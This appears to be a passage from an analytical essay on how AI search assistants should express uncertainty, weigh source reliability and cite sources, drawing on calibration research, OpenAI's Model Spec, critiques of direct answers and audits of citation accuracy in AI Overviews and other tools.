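Some researchers have tried to make a model's stated confidence depend on the quality of what it retrieved. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four small open models answer questions from retrieved passages and give a confidence between 0 and 100%. In one test, adding contradictory passages to a good one left the models about as confident as before, and adding irrelevant passages made them more confident.

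The researchers then set out three rules for how a model ought to behave:

1. If the passages contradict one another, it should fall back on what it learned in training, with the confidence it would have had without any passages.
2. If a passage is irrelevant, adding it should change nothing.
3. If no passage helps, the model should again answer from its training.

To teach these rules, the researchers built sets of passages that were contradictory, mixed with harmless padding, or useless. Each model wrote a judgement of every passage and then of the whole set, followed by an answer and a confidence level. The researchers filtered these responses down to about 2,000 and trained the models on them, which improved calibration.

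The odds arithmetic gives the same rules in simple cases. An irrelevant passage is equally likely to turn up whether or not *p* is true, so it multiplies the odds by one. If two equally reliable sources contradict each other, one multiplies the odds by four and the other divides them by four, which leaves them unchanged.

The rule about contradictions goes wrong when sources are unequally reliable. Suppose the medicines agency, right 95% of the time, says velorin raises blood pressure, and a shop that sells velorin, right 60% of the time, says it doesn't. Starting from even odds that velorin raises blood pressure, the agency's claim multiplies the odds by 19 and the shop's divides them by 1.5, leaving nearly 13 to 1, or a probability of 0.93. An assistant that fell back on its training would discard a strong warning because the shop disagreed. Liu and colleagues justify their rule by saying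 that a model can't reliably determine which outside evidence is correct. That is reasonable for their experiment, in which another model was instructed to write the false passages, but on the open web the publisher's name is often a good clue.

The confidence their models give estimates how likely the answer is to be right, so it corresponds to the 0.77 that the one-standard view calls for, not to the 0.90. But the method doesn't estimate *f* and *r* separately, and an assistant with only the combined figure can't tell whether to reread the article or look for a better one.

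Liu and colleagues also mention having the model answer several times and checking whether the answers agree. This seems better suited to *f*. A model that reads an article the same way ten times has probably understood it, but that agreement is no evidence that the article is right.

### Why the wording still differs

A single standard of confidence doesn't lead to a single form of words, because "the magazine says velorin works" and "velorin works" are different propositions with different chances of being true. With the figures above, an assistant might write:

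| What the assistant is stating | Chance that it holds | Wording that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| The magazine says velorin reduces cramps | 0.90 | "A health magazine says velorin reduces cramps." |
| Velorin reduces cramps | 0.77 | "Velorin probably reduces cramps." |
| All three claims behind the advice are true | About 0.46 | "I can't tell from these pages whether velorin is worth it for you." |

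If the woman asked whether velorin works, the sentence in the top row leaves out how likely that is, and she may assume the assistant is as confident that velorin works as it is about what the magazine says. A better reply would be "A health magazine says velorin reduces cramps, and that's probably right, though the article doesn't mention any trial."

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes the Model Spec, a document about how it wants its models to behave. It revised the document on 18 August 2026 and again on 29 October. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August changes included clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises and a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

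The latest edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, the October edition, reorganises the guidance around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed guidance on style. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new edition philosophically and practically similar to the old one.

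The edition of 27 October 2025 gives more detail, though some of its wording may have changed since. In it, OpenAI (2025) asks the assistant to express uncertainty whenever this would, or should, affect what the user does. The assistant should be more explicit about its uncertainty when it is less sure or when a wrong answer could cause more harm. It should use everyday phrases such as "I think" and avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. This fits the one-standard view because the decision to hedge depends on the effect on the user rather than the form of the sentence.

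Under a separate rule, "Do not lie", the assistant should be forthright about its confidence, and deliberately withholding information counts as a lie of omission if that information would materially change the user's understanding. An assistant that thought the magazine's claim was doubtful but relayed it without saying so would come close to breaking this rule. A user or developer has to override the rule explicitly, whereas context alone can override the advice on uncertainty.

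Neither passage has a rule that separates relaying from concluding. The closest thing is a suggested phrase, "If my sources are correct", for cases where it helps the user to know where the doubt comes from. (Newsroom America's summary of the 2026 edition doesn't mention such a rule either, but a short news report could easily leave out something so specific.)

The 2025 edition includes two relevant worked examples. In one, a user asks for the population of Paraguay. The approved answer, written after a web search, gives an estimate of nearly seven million and names its sources. Another answer puts the current population at about 6.1 million "according to the 2022 national census". OpenAI marks this answer as a violation, even though it names a respectable source, because the information is likely out of date.

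The other example is about why one company wants to buy another. The approved answer mentions reports that the buyer is interested for one reason, adds that it "might" also have another, and notes that neither company has confirmed anything. OpenAI rejects both an answer that states the reason as fact and one that dismisses the question as speculation. In the approved answer, the assistant attributes what it read and hedges what it worked out for itself, as defenders of different hedges recommend. But the answer fits a single standard just as well, because the assistant can be fairly sure that the reports exist and has to guess at the motive.

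OpenAI treats opinions separately and says that when a user asks for a "take", the assistant should present its answer as subjective instead of uncertain. "Velorin isn't worth the risk for you" is partly a take, since it depends on how much the woman minds being woken by cramps, which no calculation with *f* and *r* covers. The assistant would do better to state its assumption: "If the cramps are only a nuisance, I'd avoid it."

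All of this is evidence only of how OpenAI wants ChatGPT to behave. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

### Whether an assistant can know how reliable a source is

The arithmetic assumes that *r* is known, but an assistant often has no good way to find it. It may never have come across the health magazine before. Even a long record of the magazine's mistakes wouldn't be enough, because *r* depends on the claim as well as the source. Suppose the magazine, which is right 80% of the time in the sense used above, reports that velorin cures cramps overnight, a claim the assistant had considered 10% likely. The report raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, which is a probability of only 31%. If the assistant had already considered a claim 90% likely, the magazine's report would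 raise the probability to 97%.

One reply is that an assistant can be calibrated without investigating every page separately. Developers can collect a few hundred claims that the assistant relayed from health magazines, sort them by how surprising they were, and have experts check how many in each group were true. The assistant then only needs to recognise which group a new claim belongs to. How well current models judge the reliability of claims they find in a search has to be tested, and the results could limit how far this view can be put into practice.

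Staying silent about *r* doesn't help either, because readers draw conclusions from an assistant's choice of source. They treat that choice as a judgement about the magazine, even when the assistant knows nothing about it.

Still, the objection has some force when *r* is unknown. If *r* could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.95, then with *f* and *g* as before, the probability that velorin works could be anywhere from 0.50 to about 0.90. "Probably" would suggest that the assistant knows more than it does. To be honest about this, the assistant should say something like "One magazine I know nothing about says it works, and I found nothing to confirm that." This is mostly attribution, so the two views lead to nearly the same answer here. The only difference is that under the one-standard view, the assistant should also admit that *r* is unknown.

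### Whether an assistant should judge sources at all

The other worry is about the power an assistant would have if it attached a level of trust to everything it relayed. It would be grading newspapers, clinics, churches and governments for an enormous audience. Publishers would have reason to complain about low grades and to tailor their pages to get higher ones. Readers who would have disagreed with a grade might never learn that it was open to dispute.

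The natural reply is that an assistant already judges sources when it decides which of them to use. Leaving the magazine out of an answer is a harsher judgment than any hedge, and the reader can't see it. If the assistant states its doubt instead, the reader can at least dispute it.

This works better as a defence of doubting claims than of grading publishers. "This magazine is often wrong" is a new assertion about a named business. On the Munich court's reasoning, it would probably be the AI company's own statement, and the magazine could sue if it were false. An assistant's misjudgment would also reach everyone who asks, whereas readers who judge a magazine for themselves make different mistakes, some trusting it too much and others too little. People who compared the assistant's answers would find that they agree, but that agreement would not be independent confirmation, just as a source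 that copies another does not confirm it.

An assistant can avoid most of this by saying why it doubts the particular claim, and only when the doubt might change what the reader does. "The only evidence I found is one small trial" conveys the low probability without judging anyone, and the woman can check it by opening the clinic's report.

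## The view that assistants should point to sources more and conclude less

Some researchers would prefer that the assistant mostly give the woman the clinic's report and the agency's page to read for herself. An assistant that draws no conclusion doesn't have to decide how sure to sound about one. The argument for this approach comes from information retrieval, the field that studies search engines, and its best-known version is a reply to a proposal by Google researchers.

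### The proposal to replace the list

A search engine that returns ranked links leaves the user to choose among possible answers. Metzler, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Search*, called this "a rather significant cognitive burden" and argued that people with a question would rather ask an expert. The language models of the time wrote fluently, but they made things up and couldn't say where anything came from. The researchers called them dilettantes. They proposed a single model that would learn which documents say what, replace the search index, and write the answer itself. (It was a research proposal, they noted, and not a plan for any Google product.)

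"Rethinking Search" uses the example of a question about the health benefits and risks of red wine. A search engine returns relevant pages with snippets. A language model writes a coherent paragraph but gives the reader no idea how authoritative it is. The paper's proposed system would write the paragraph and cite a source for each claim, as a good Wikipedia article does. On controversial topics, it would cover both sides fairly. Most of today's assistants still search an index, but their answers look a lot like the proposed system's.

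Shah and Bender (2022) argued in *Situating Search* that the plan had both technical and conceptual flaws. Their technical objection was that language models only manipulate the form of language, so they can't reason and nobody should trust them as sources. That objection is weaker now, since current models solve problems that clearly take reasoning.

The conceptual objection applies however good the models are. Bender, a linguist, writes in her newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, that even if a chatbot could somehow always answer correctly, it would still interrupt people's process of making sense of information.

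Shah and Bender also complained that Metzler and colleagues had no evidence that anyone was asking for such a system. This point is weaker, because a decade earlier *Addressing People's Information Needs* had described answering people directly as a longstanding goal of search engines. That was an engineers' goal, but *The dilemma of the direct answer* (Potthast, Hagen and Stein, 2021), which is critical of direct answers, accepts that users seem to prefer them.

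### Finding out by comparing

People often don't know what their question depends on until they see several answers to it. Bender describes a friend who needed a 24-hour advice nurse. They found a number and waited on hold for a long time, but the nurse they reached couldn't help because the friend was on the wrong health plan. Bender told the University of Washington in *Preserving context and user intent in the future of web search* (2022) that with a website that just gave links, "the different plans would have been quickly identifiable."

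The same thing could happen with velorin if the woman asks whether it helps with cramps and doesn't mention her blood-pressure tablets. "Velorin probably reduces cramps" may be a well-calibrated answer, but a link titled "Velorin and high blood pressure" would show her that she should have asked about her blood pressure too.

A good assistant might instead ask what medicines she takes. Shah and Bender thought that replacing a human specialist who asks such questions would need "science-fiction level advances", but chatbots now routinely ask follow-up questions. Still, an assistant may not ask about everything relevant, and a list gives her a chance to notice something it missed. She might not notice, though. Shah and Bender admit that their caller might see the names of the health plans and not realise that they matter.

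They also think that searching teaches people how to judge the next answer. Somebody shopping for a mattress may not know what one should cost or which features to compare, and learns both by browsing. Bender (2024) develops this argument in a later talk, saying that making search easier takes away this practice. Only experiments can show how much people learn from lists, or how often they open the links.

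### What a single answer leaves out

Shah and Bender imagine a tenant who types "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" The matching pages come from state and local governments, religious and secular charities, and some predatory organisations. An assistant might blend a few of these into one answer and cite one or two. Even if every statement in it is true, the tenant wouldn't learn what other kinds of help exist, or that some of the people offering help are dangerous.

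*Conversational Search* (2020) summarises a research seminar talk in which Potthast described this drawback. Direct answers are fast and convenient, but the user accepts a risk of errors and "a reduced hypothesis space for decision making", meaning that they consider fewer possibilities. More accurate models reduce the risk of errors but don't widen the range of possibilities the user considers.

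Metzler and colleagues proposed to address this by presenting both sides of a controversy. Shah and Bender reply that knowing several views exist isn't much use without knowing how widely people hold each one and what kinds of sources support it. An assistant that gives a fringe theory equal space because it contradicts the mainstream one creates what journalists call false balance. In 2022, Shah and Bender thought language models were far from being able to avoid this reliably. Their argument doesn't show that this limitation is permanent, and if an assistant can accurately describe how widely each view is held and what kinds of sources support it, much of the objection to written answers disappears.

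### Why a short hedge can't replace the sources

Bender's usual example is a medical query that returns links to the Mayo Clinic, WebMD, the television doctor Dr. Oz and a patients' forum. Readers already know something about these sources and can decide how far to trust each one. She doesn't discuss hedges, but her example suggests that a word like "probably" is a poor substitute for the list, because it doesn't show readers where a claim came from.

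A single page that is right 80% of the time raises the chance that velorin works from 0.50 to 0.80, by the odds arithmetic of the one-standard view. Five independent pages of the same quality also give 0.80 if three say yes and two say no, because the two noes cancel two of the yeses.

"Velorin probably works" is equally accurate in both cases, but it leaves out that the sources are split in one of them. Given only that sentence, the woman can't discount a source she distrusts. If she could see all five pages, she might recognise one of the three favourable ones as a shop that sells velorin and ignore it, which would leave two against two, or 0.50.

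This objection is a good argument against replacing sources with a hedge, but a weaker one for showing only links. A user who reads "Three sites say it works, including one that sells it, and two say it doesn't" learns most of what she would have learned from the list of links. An assistant can therefore meet much of the objection by reporting what its sources say, as long as it identifies them and doesn't leave out any that complicate the answer.

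### What people read into a list

A list of sources can mislead a reader, as a written answer can, even though the assistant makes no claim about velorin itself. People treat the first link as the best one and assume that nothing important is missing. If the clinic's report comes first, with the snippet "People who took velorin had fewer night cramps than people who took a placebo," a woman who reads no further gets much the same message as she would from the bare cited sentence. Still, the Munich court was more lenient towards lists than towards written answers.

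Shah and Bender acknowledge that lists of search results can also mislead. They cite Safiya Noble's work on searches for "Black girls" that returned pages of links to pornography, and they say that users can easily take such a page as a picture of how the world is. They also call existing search engines "clearly insufficient", because people who spread misinformation can manipulate the rankings so that their pages appear beside credible ones. They defend lists only as better than a single answer, because a user who sees the results can at least ask where they came from and what is missing.

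Another of Shah and Bender's examples counts against pointing to sources. In 2021, Google answered "What is the ugliest language in India?" with a highlighted snippet naming Kannada, which about 40 million people speak. Adding "probably" would not have helped. They say the system should have challenged the idea that there is an ugliest language. A list of links can't do that unless one of the linked pages does, so the assistant would have to say something of its own.

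An ordinary results page isn't a neutral alternative to an assistant's choice of sources either. Xu and colleagues compared the sites cited in AI Overviews with those on the first page of results for the same query. They used a credibility scale from 0 to 1 built from expert and public ratings of news sites, on which Reuters scores 1.00 and Facebook about 0.41. The cited sites averaged 0.73 and the first-page results 0.61, partly because half the first-page links led to social media and similar platforms, such as YouTube, compared with 14% of the overviews' citations.

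Nearly 30% of the cited domains appeared nowhere on the first page. They weren't worse, and in fact scored slightly higher than the rest.

The overviews' advantage depends on how far down the page a reader looks, however:

| First-page links counted | Average for the overview's sources | Average for those links |
|---|---|---|
| Top link only | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| Top three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| Top five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
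| Top ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

The middle column changes because not every query has a scored link near the top. On average, someone who opens only the first link or two would land on a slightly more credible site than the sites the overview cites.

These scores were missing for about 40% of the overviews' citations and half the first-page links, and a separate measure based on how news sites link to one another showed no clear difference. An earlier study by Aral, Li and Zuo had found that AI Overviews cited less credible sources than ordinary search. That study used a coarser set of ratings, but this probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because Xu and colleagues still found that the overviews cited more credible sources when they used ratings from the same organisation. The two studies also used different queries and ran at different times.

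A site's reputation also doesn't show whether its page on velorin is right. And even if the overviews choose better sources, Google could show those eight or so links without writing anything above them. The finding supports letting an assistant choose what people read, which it can do while concluding less.

An assistant that only points to sources still needs to hedge about its search. It might say, "These are the two most relevant pages I found, and I could open only one of them." Without a remark like this, the user can't tell whether the list came from a thorough search or a poor one.

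### When a list won't do

Reading the eight pages that a typical AI Overview cites would take 24 minutes, at three minutes each. That may be worth it for a drug the woman will take every night, but few people would read that long to check the height of Mount Fuji. She might also read all eight pages and still misjudge them, because she isn't a pharmacist.

Voice assistants have less room for a list, and Potthast noted that they usually don't even tell users that other answers exist. WordDisk's *Before buying a voice assistant for Christmas, you should worry about misinformation* describes two experiments in which people who heard unsourced information from a voice assistant found it as credible as information from a trustworthy source, while those who read an unsourced web snippet treated it as if it came from an untrustworthy source.

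A voice assistant can still point to sources. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) suggests that a system could tell the user in conversation which documents might be relevant. It takes only a few seconds to say, "I found a warning from the medicines agency and a small trial from a clinic. Which would you like to hear?" Listing eight sources this way would be impractical. *Voice-Based Assistants as Intermediaries* (Greussing, Jonas and Taddicken, 2025) also reports that researchers know little about how people use voice assistants for open-ended questions that require weighing information.

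An assistant that acts for its user has even less choice about whether to draw conclusions. If the woman asks it to order something for her cramps, it either puts velorin in the basket or leaves it out. It can show her the sources before ordering, and for velorin it should, but an assistant that did so before every purchase would be useless. For other purchases, it has to reach a conclusion and decide whether it is sure enough to act.

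### Answering some questions, or showing the disagreement

One compromise is for assistants to answer settled questions themselves and point to sources on disputed ones. Shah and Bender come close to accepting the first half, since they agree that a conversational system can help with simple look-ups. But they still worry about questions like how many drinks someone on the painkiller OxyContin can have, where a confident wrong answer could injure the person who asked. An advice nurse's phone number also seems simple to look up, but the right number depends on the person's health plan.

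Under this compromise, the assistant would state settled facts plainly and rarely hedge. Readers would take an answer as a sign that the matter is settled, so the assistant has to judge accurately which matters are. When it shows only links, it should explain why in one line, such as "Researchers disagree about this, so here are the main papers" or "I couldn't find a reliable answer." Google holds back AI Overviews on some sensitive or fast-changing topics without publishing its criteria, and AI Mode shows links instead when its confidence is low. A user who sees only links therefore can't tell whether experts disagree, the system was unsure, or the company preferred to avoid the subject.

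The other compromise is to give an answer and show the disagreement with it. Search engines can do this without writing a long answer. Wu, Sanderson and colleagues tested a results page that displayed several answers at once in *Providing Direct Answers in Search Results* (2020). To meet Shah and Bender's objection, though, the assistant would have to say who holds each view and how good their evidence is. It would report each source's claims with the confidence the source expresses, and hedge in its own voice only when it weighs the sources against each other.

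For the five pages on whether velorin works, the assistant might write, "Three sites say velorin works and two say it doesn't. One of the three sells it, and the other four are evenly split, so I can't tell." If the woman knows something about one of those sites that the assistant doesn't, she can still reach a different conclusion.

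## Whether answers say what their sources say

An assistant that tells the woman "Three sites say velorin works and two say it doesn't" is right only if it read all five sites correctly. All three views depend to some extent on assistants reporting sources accurately. People who want different hedges expect a relayed claim to match its source, and people who want one standard need to know how often it does. Even people who prefer pointing to sources let an assistant report briefly who holds which view. Audits have estimated that the cited pages support anywhere from under half to nearly nine-tenths of AI answers, and much of that spread comes from how the researchers counted.

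### Scoring citations

Researchers score an answer by splitting it into statements, opening the pages cited for each one, and judging whether those pages support it. The judge may be a person or a language model. *Citation recall* is the share of statements that are fully supported by their citations. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany.

Suppose the assistant gives the woman this answer:

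| Sentence | Pages cited | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "In a small trial, people who took velorin had fewer night cramps." | Clinic | The clinic's report backs it |
| "Velorin raises blood pressure." | Clinic, agency | The agency's page backs it, but the clinic's report doesn't mention it |
| "Stretching before bed also helps." | None | No support |
| "Most pharmacies sell velorin." | None | No support |

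Two of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 50%. Two of the three citations are good, so precision is 67%. An assistant has to do well on both, because one that cited every page on the web for every sentence would have high recall but very low precision.

A citation can be good even if the page supports only part of the sentence. If the assistant wrote "Velorin reduced cramps in a small trial but raises blood pressure" and cited one page for each claim, both citations would be good because the pages together support the whole sentence.

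In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) set out these scores and applied them to four commercial assistants, including Perplexity and Microsoft's Bing Chat. They asked each assistant 1,450 questions and had people judge the replies. Citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence. In one reply, an assistant wrote that the James Webb Space Telescope had captured the first direct image of an exoplanet, a planet that orbits another star. The NASA page it cited reported only that researchers had used Webb to confirm an exoplanet for the first time.

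Those percentages are now out of date, but another finding may still hold. Replies that people rated more helpful tended to have less accurate citations, with a correlation of −0.96. Liu and colleagues suspect that some assistants copied or closely paraphrased web pages, which kept their citations accurate but filled their replies with sentences that didn't answer the question. If they are right, an assistant may become less useful as it follows its sources more closely.

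The raters judged whether a reader would accept each sentence with "According to the cited pages" in front of it. This test treats any sentence with a citation and no other framing as a report of what the source says, whatever the assistant meant by it. It also doesn't measure whether the sentence is true. For example, stretching before bed may well help with cramps, even though the answer cites nothing for it.

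### Two audits of AI Overviews

The 2026 audit by Xu and colleagues used a language model to break 7,491 overviews into 98,020 single claims. The model then compared each claim with the pages that the overview cited and gave it one of five labels:

| Finding | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear support | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Looser support | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m., which the sources implied but didn't state |
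| Sources conflict | 1.4% | Two pages gave different years for a film |
| A source contradicts it | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, when the sources had it looping around without entering orbit |
| No source mentions it | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on a site called AXS |

The last three rows make up the 11.0% of claims that count as unsupported. The median overview had support for 93% of its claims, and 42% of overviews had support for every claim, but 205 overviews had support for fewer than half of their claims.

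The 11.0% rate of unsupported claims is probably too high. The researchers didn't collect text from social-media and video sites, and more than half of the unsupported claims came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of those claims, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather claims were also hard to check, because temperatures had changed by the time the researchers opened the cited pages.

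The overviews reported credible sites about as accurately as less credible ones, so Google could pick better sources and still misreport them just as often.

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, got a much worse result from the same product. In mid-September they put 3,611 health questions to Google from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations. They checked the overviews with a classifier, a model trained to compare statements with documents, which rated 47.1% of the cited statements it could check as supported. People rechecked a hundred of these ratings and found the classifier too strict, so the researchers corrected the estimate to 56.7%, with a margin of about twelve points either way. A fifth of all statements were factual claims with no citation.

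In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, which was not on any of the cited pages.

### Why the figures are so far apart

Xu and colleagues also looked at health queries, where they found support for 94.8% of claims. The two figures for health answers from one product in one year are therefore roughly 95% and 57%.

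Agnoli and colleagues point out that their questions were much harder than the trending searches in the other audit. That must account for some of the gap, but difficulty seems to have a modest effect in their data, where the classifier found support for 52% of cited statements on the simplest questions and 46% on the most complex. The rules for counting probably matter at least as much.

| Audit | What counts as one item | What the judge compares it with | Share supported |
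|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | A whole sentence, with or without a citation | The pages cited for that sentence | 51.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | A single claim | Every page cited anywhere in the overview | 89.0% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | A statement with a citation | The pages cited for that statement | 56.7% after correction |

Splitting sentences into claims makes a large difference by itself to how much of an answer researchers count as unsupported. If each sentence contains three claims, and each claim independently has an 89% chance of being supported, the chance that all three are supported is 0.89 × 0.89 × 0.89, or about 70%. They would then find the same answer 11% unsupported if they counted claims and about 30% unsupported if they counted sentences.

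The 2023 study counted uncited statements as failures, whereas Agnoli and colleagues reported them separately. Counting them as failures would lower Agnoli and colleagues' figure from 56.7% to about 40%.

The middle column of the table matters most to a reader who clicks. If an overview gives the agency's warning with a link to the clinic, a judge who checks every cited page will find the warning and pass the claim, but the woman, who opens the link beside the sentence, won't find it. The stricter rule is the right one for her, and an 11% failure rate is too optimistic.

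### Unsupported and false

Agnoli and colleagues also had a model mark each overview against criteria that physicians had written for that question. An overview's score for accuracy and completeness was unrelated to how well its citations supported it (a correlation of 0.01). Overviews with no citations scored 40.4%, and those with citations scored 39.2%.

This fits the idea that unsupported sentences are often true, but it is only limited evidence for it. Of the accuracy points that overviews lost, 89% were for leaving something out and 11% were for stating something wrong, so we can't infer much from the scores about whether the unsupported sentences were true. Some of the errors were serious. Where physicians had named a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of overviews made at least one.

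When an assistant attributes a claim to a source, the source needs to support it, even if the claim is true. In Xu and colleagues' audit, the most common failure was a claim that no cited page mentioned. Such a claim may be true, but adding "according to" and the name of a cited page would make the sentence false.

### Long reports and missing sides

An answer can have perfect recall and precision and still mislead by leaving something out, as a reply would if it reported only the clinic's trial.

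In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) checked whether answers left out one side of a debate, as well as whether their claims lacked support. They tested ordinary search assistants and deep-research systems, which run many searches and write long reports. Of their 303 questions, 168 were about debated subjects and were often slanted, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" They called an answer one-sided unless it included statements both for and against.

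In August 2025, the share of debated questions that the deep-research systems answered one-sidedly ranged from 54.7% (OpenAI's GPT-5) to 94.8% (Microsoft's Copilot). A one-sided answer isn't always bad, because somebody who asks why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels might reasonably want only the reasons. But a person who doesn't know the premise is disputed won't learn that from a one-sided answer.

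Venkit and colleagues also rated how confident the answers to debated questions sounded. None of Copilot's one-sided answers got the top confidence rating. Its tone was appropriately restrained, but it still left out the other side almost every time, and hedging can't make up for that omission.

Support varied even more. The share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources backed ran from 12.5% for GPT-5 to 97.5% for Perplexity's deep-research mode. The 97.5% figure is hard to believe, because 58% of that system's citations were accurate, which is unlikely if almost none of its relevant statements had support. The language model that judged support agreed only moderately with people (a correlation of 0.62), and all these systems are now more than a year old. GPT-5's result still shows that a long report doesn't have to be badly sourced.

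### Testing whether the model used the page

None of these audits can show whether citations are faithful, because reading an answer doesn't reveal where the model got a claim. Researchers therefore change what the model reads and check whether the citation changes. Khan and Bhuyan gave a model five passages and had it end each sentence with one citation. They then took four words from one of its sentences and inserted them in a passage it hadn't cited for that sentence. This moved one citation from an article about Heath Ledger to the plot of a Batman cartoon.

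The original passage stayed in place, so a model that cites by meaning should have kept citing it. The citation switched for 9.1%, 14.0% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages.

Wallat and colleagues, who devised the test, had reported that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful in a much larger model. Khan and Bhuyan object that the earlier study didn't measure how often the model would have cited the altered passage anyway. In a variant of the test, they planted the words in a passage that the model already cited for a different sentence, so the citation rate without the planted words was 100%. Planting the words lowered the rate, with the model citing the passage somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time. Without the baseline for comparison, those figures would look like strong evidence of unfaithful citation.

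They then tested three search agents that other researchers had built from the same small model by rewarding it for correct answers. Two of the agents followed planted words about as often as the original model, and the third slightly more often. The experiment was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points. A developer who wants faithful citations will probably have to reward them directly, since getting better at answering didn't help.

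The test can be wrong in both directions. A model might take its answer from the Ledger article but attach the wrong citation number. Or it might draw the answer from its training and still cite the Ledger article every time, so the citation doesn't show where the answer came from. To find out whether web pages affect the answer itself, Agnoli and colleagues suggest comparing the advice Google's model gives with and without a search.

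An unfaithful citation can mislead the woman about what the advice depends on. Suppose the assistant writes "I'd avoid velorin, because the medicines agency warns against it", but would have given the same advice without seeing the agency's page. She may wrongly assume that the advice would change if the agency withdrew its warning.

### What happens to a source's caution

Citation audits aren't much use for finding lost hedges. Xu and colleagues told their model to skip speculative statements when it broke overviews into claims, so a sentence like "velorin may help" would probably never reach the judge. "Velorin reduces night-time leg cramps" would reach it, but the judge could pass the sentence as loosely supported because the clinic's report does describe fewer cramps, even though the sentence leaves out the clinic's caution.

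In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) studied a closely related change. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and LLaMA. The models summarised 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and some also summarised 100 full medical articles.

The researchers looked for conclusions that had become broader in one of three ways. A summary might drop the limits on whom a result covered, so that "patients in the trial" became "patients". It might also put a past result in the present tense or turn a finding into a recommendation. One abstract reported that a procedure on the deep veins "was safe and could be performed successfully" in patients who had no other surgical options. DeepSeek's summary called it "a safe and effective treatment option" for them.

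"Velorin reduces night-time leg cramps" broadens the clinic's report in the same way, because it presents what happened to one group of people as a general fact about the drug.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. With a simple request for a summary, the numbers for the models were:

| Model | Summaries with a broad conclusion, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 |
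| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 |
| DeepSeek | 46 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 89 |

Across all the abstracts, and after allowing for differences in settings, Claude was the only model family whose summaries never differed significantly from the originals.

For the full medical articles, the researchers could compare models with people, because experts had summarised the same articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those in the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (odds ratio 4.85). But the experts were specialists writing for other specialists, and other writers, such as university press officers, might have drawn broader conclusions.

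Telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies had the opposite effect overall, raising the odds of a broad conclusion by a factor of 1.9. ChatGPT-4o went from 65 broad summaries in a hundred to 80, which slightly more than doubles the odds (from 65:35 to 80:20) but not the number of broad summaries. DeepSeek went from 46 to 87, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved, from 31 to 24. The true factor for all models together could plausibly be anything from 1.1 to 3.3, and nobody has established the cause of the increase.

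Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, though ChatGPT-4.5 was an exception. The tests ended in March 2025, and the pattern is too uneven to predict how current models would do.

Peters and Chin-Yee measured how broad the conclusions were, not how confident they sounded. They note that many of the broader claims still contained words like "suggests" or "may". For example, "Velorin may reduce cramps" is hedged but still broader than "People who took velorin in one small trial had fewer cramps." An assistant can keep the source's "may" while dropping the limits on what the finding covers.

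They also didn't judge whether the broader conclusions were justified. If three large trials agreed with the clinic's, "Velorin reduces cramps" might be justified. But the assistant would have drawn that conclusion from all four trials, so attributing it to the clinic would wrongly present the assistant's own synthesis as the clinic's finding.

### Whose claim it was

An assistant can also lose track of who made a claim. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) tested three AI tools on news stories, court documents and academic papers about attempts to ban TikTok in the United States. The researchers asked five questions a reporter might ask, such as what the main arguments for a ban were, and varied the number of documents from 10 to 300.

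Twelve of the 40 answers contained something that the documents didn't support. The tools seldom invented names or figures. More often they added their own interpretations, for example that an article was "written for a general audience", or stated opinions as facts. A senator's opinion at a hearing became a plain statement about the dangers of TikTok, and concerns that a newspaper had quoted from a source became the tool's own assertions. Hagar and colleagues call this attribution drift.

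Sometimes the answer kept a trace of the attribution, in phrases such as "is seen as", which look like hedges but omit whose view it is. A reader who wanted to discount the senator's view as partisan couldn't tell that it came from a senator.

The study is too small to show how common attribution drift is. One researcher coded all the answers, and the paper gives no separate count of drifted attributions. Google's NotebookLM, which attaches citations to its answers, went wrong in 2 of 15 answers, compared with 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini. Hagar and colleagues credit its citations for the difference. They may be right, but the tools differ in other ways, and two or three more bad answers from NotebookLM would have closed much of the gap.

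News stories make the problem harder because they report other people's claims. If a newspaper reports that a senator called TikTok dangerous, then "According to the newspaper, TikTok is dangerous" cites the right page but attributes the senator's claim to the newspaper, which reported only that the senator said it. A hurried citation checker would find the words on the page and approve the sentence.

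### When "according to" is wrong

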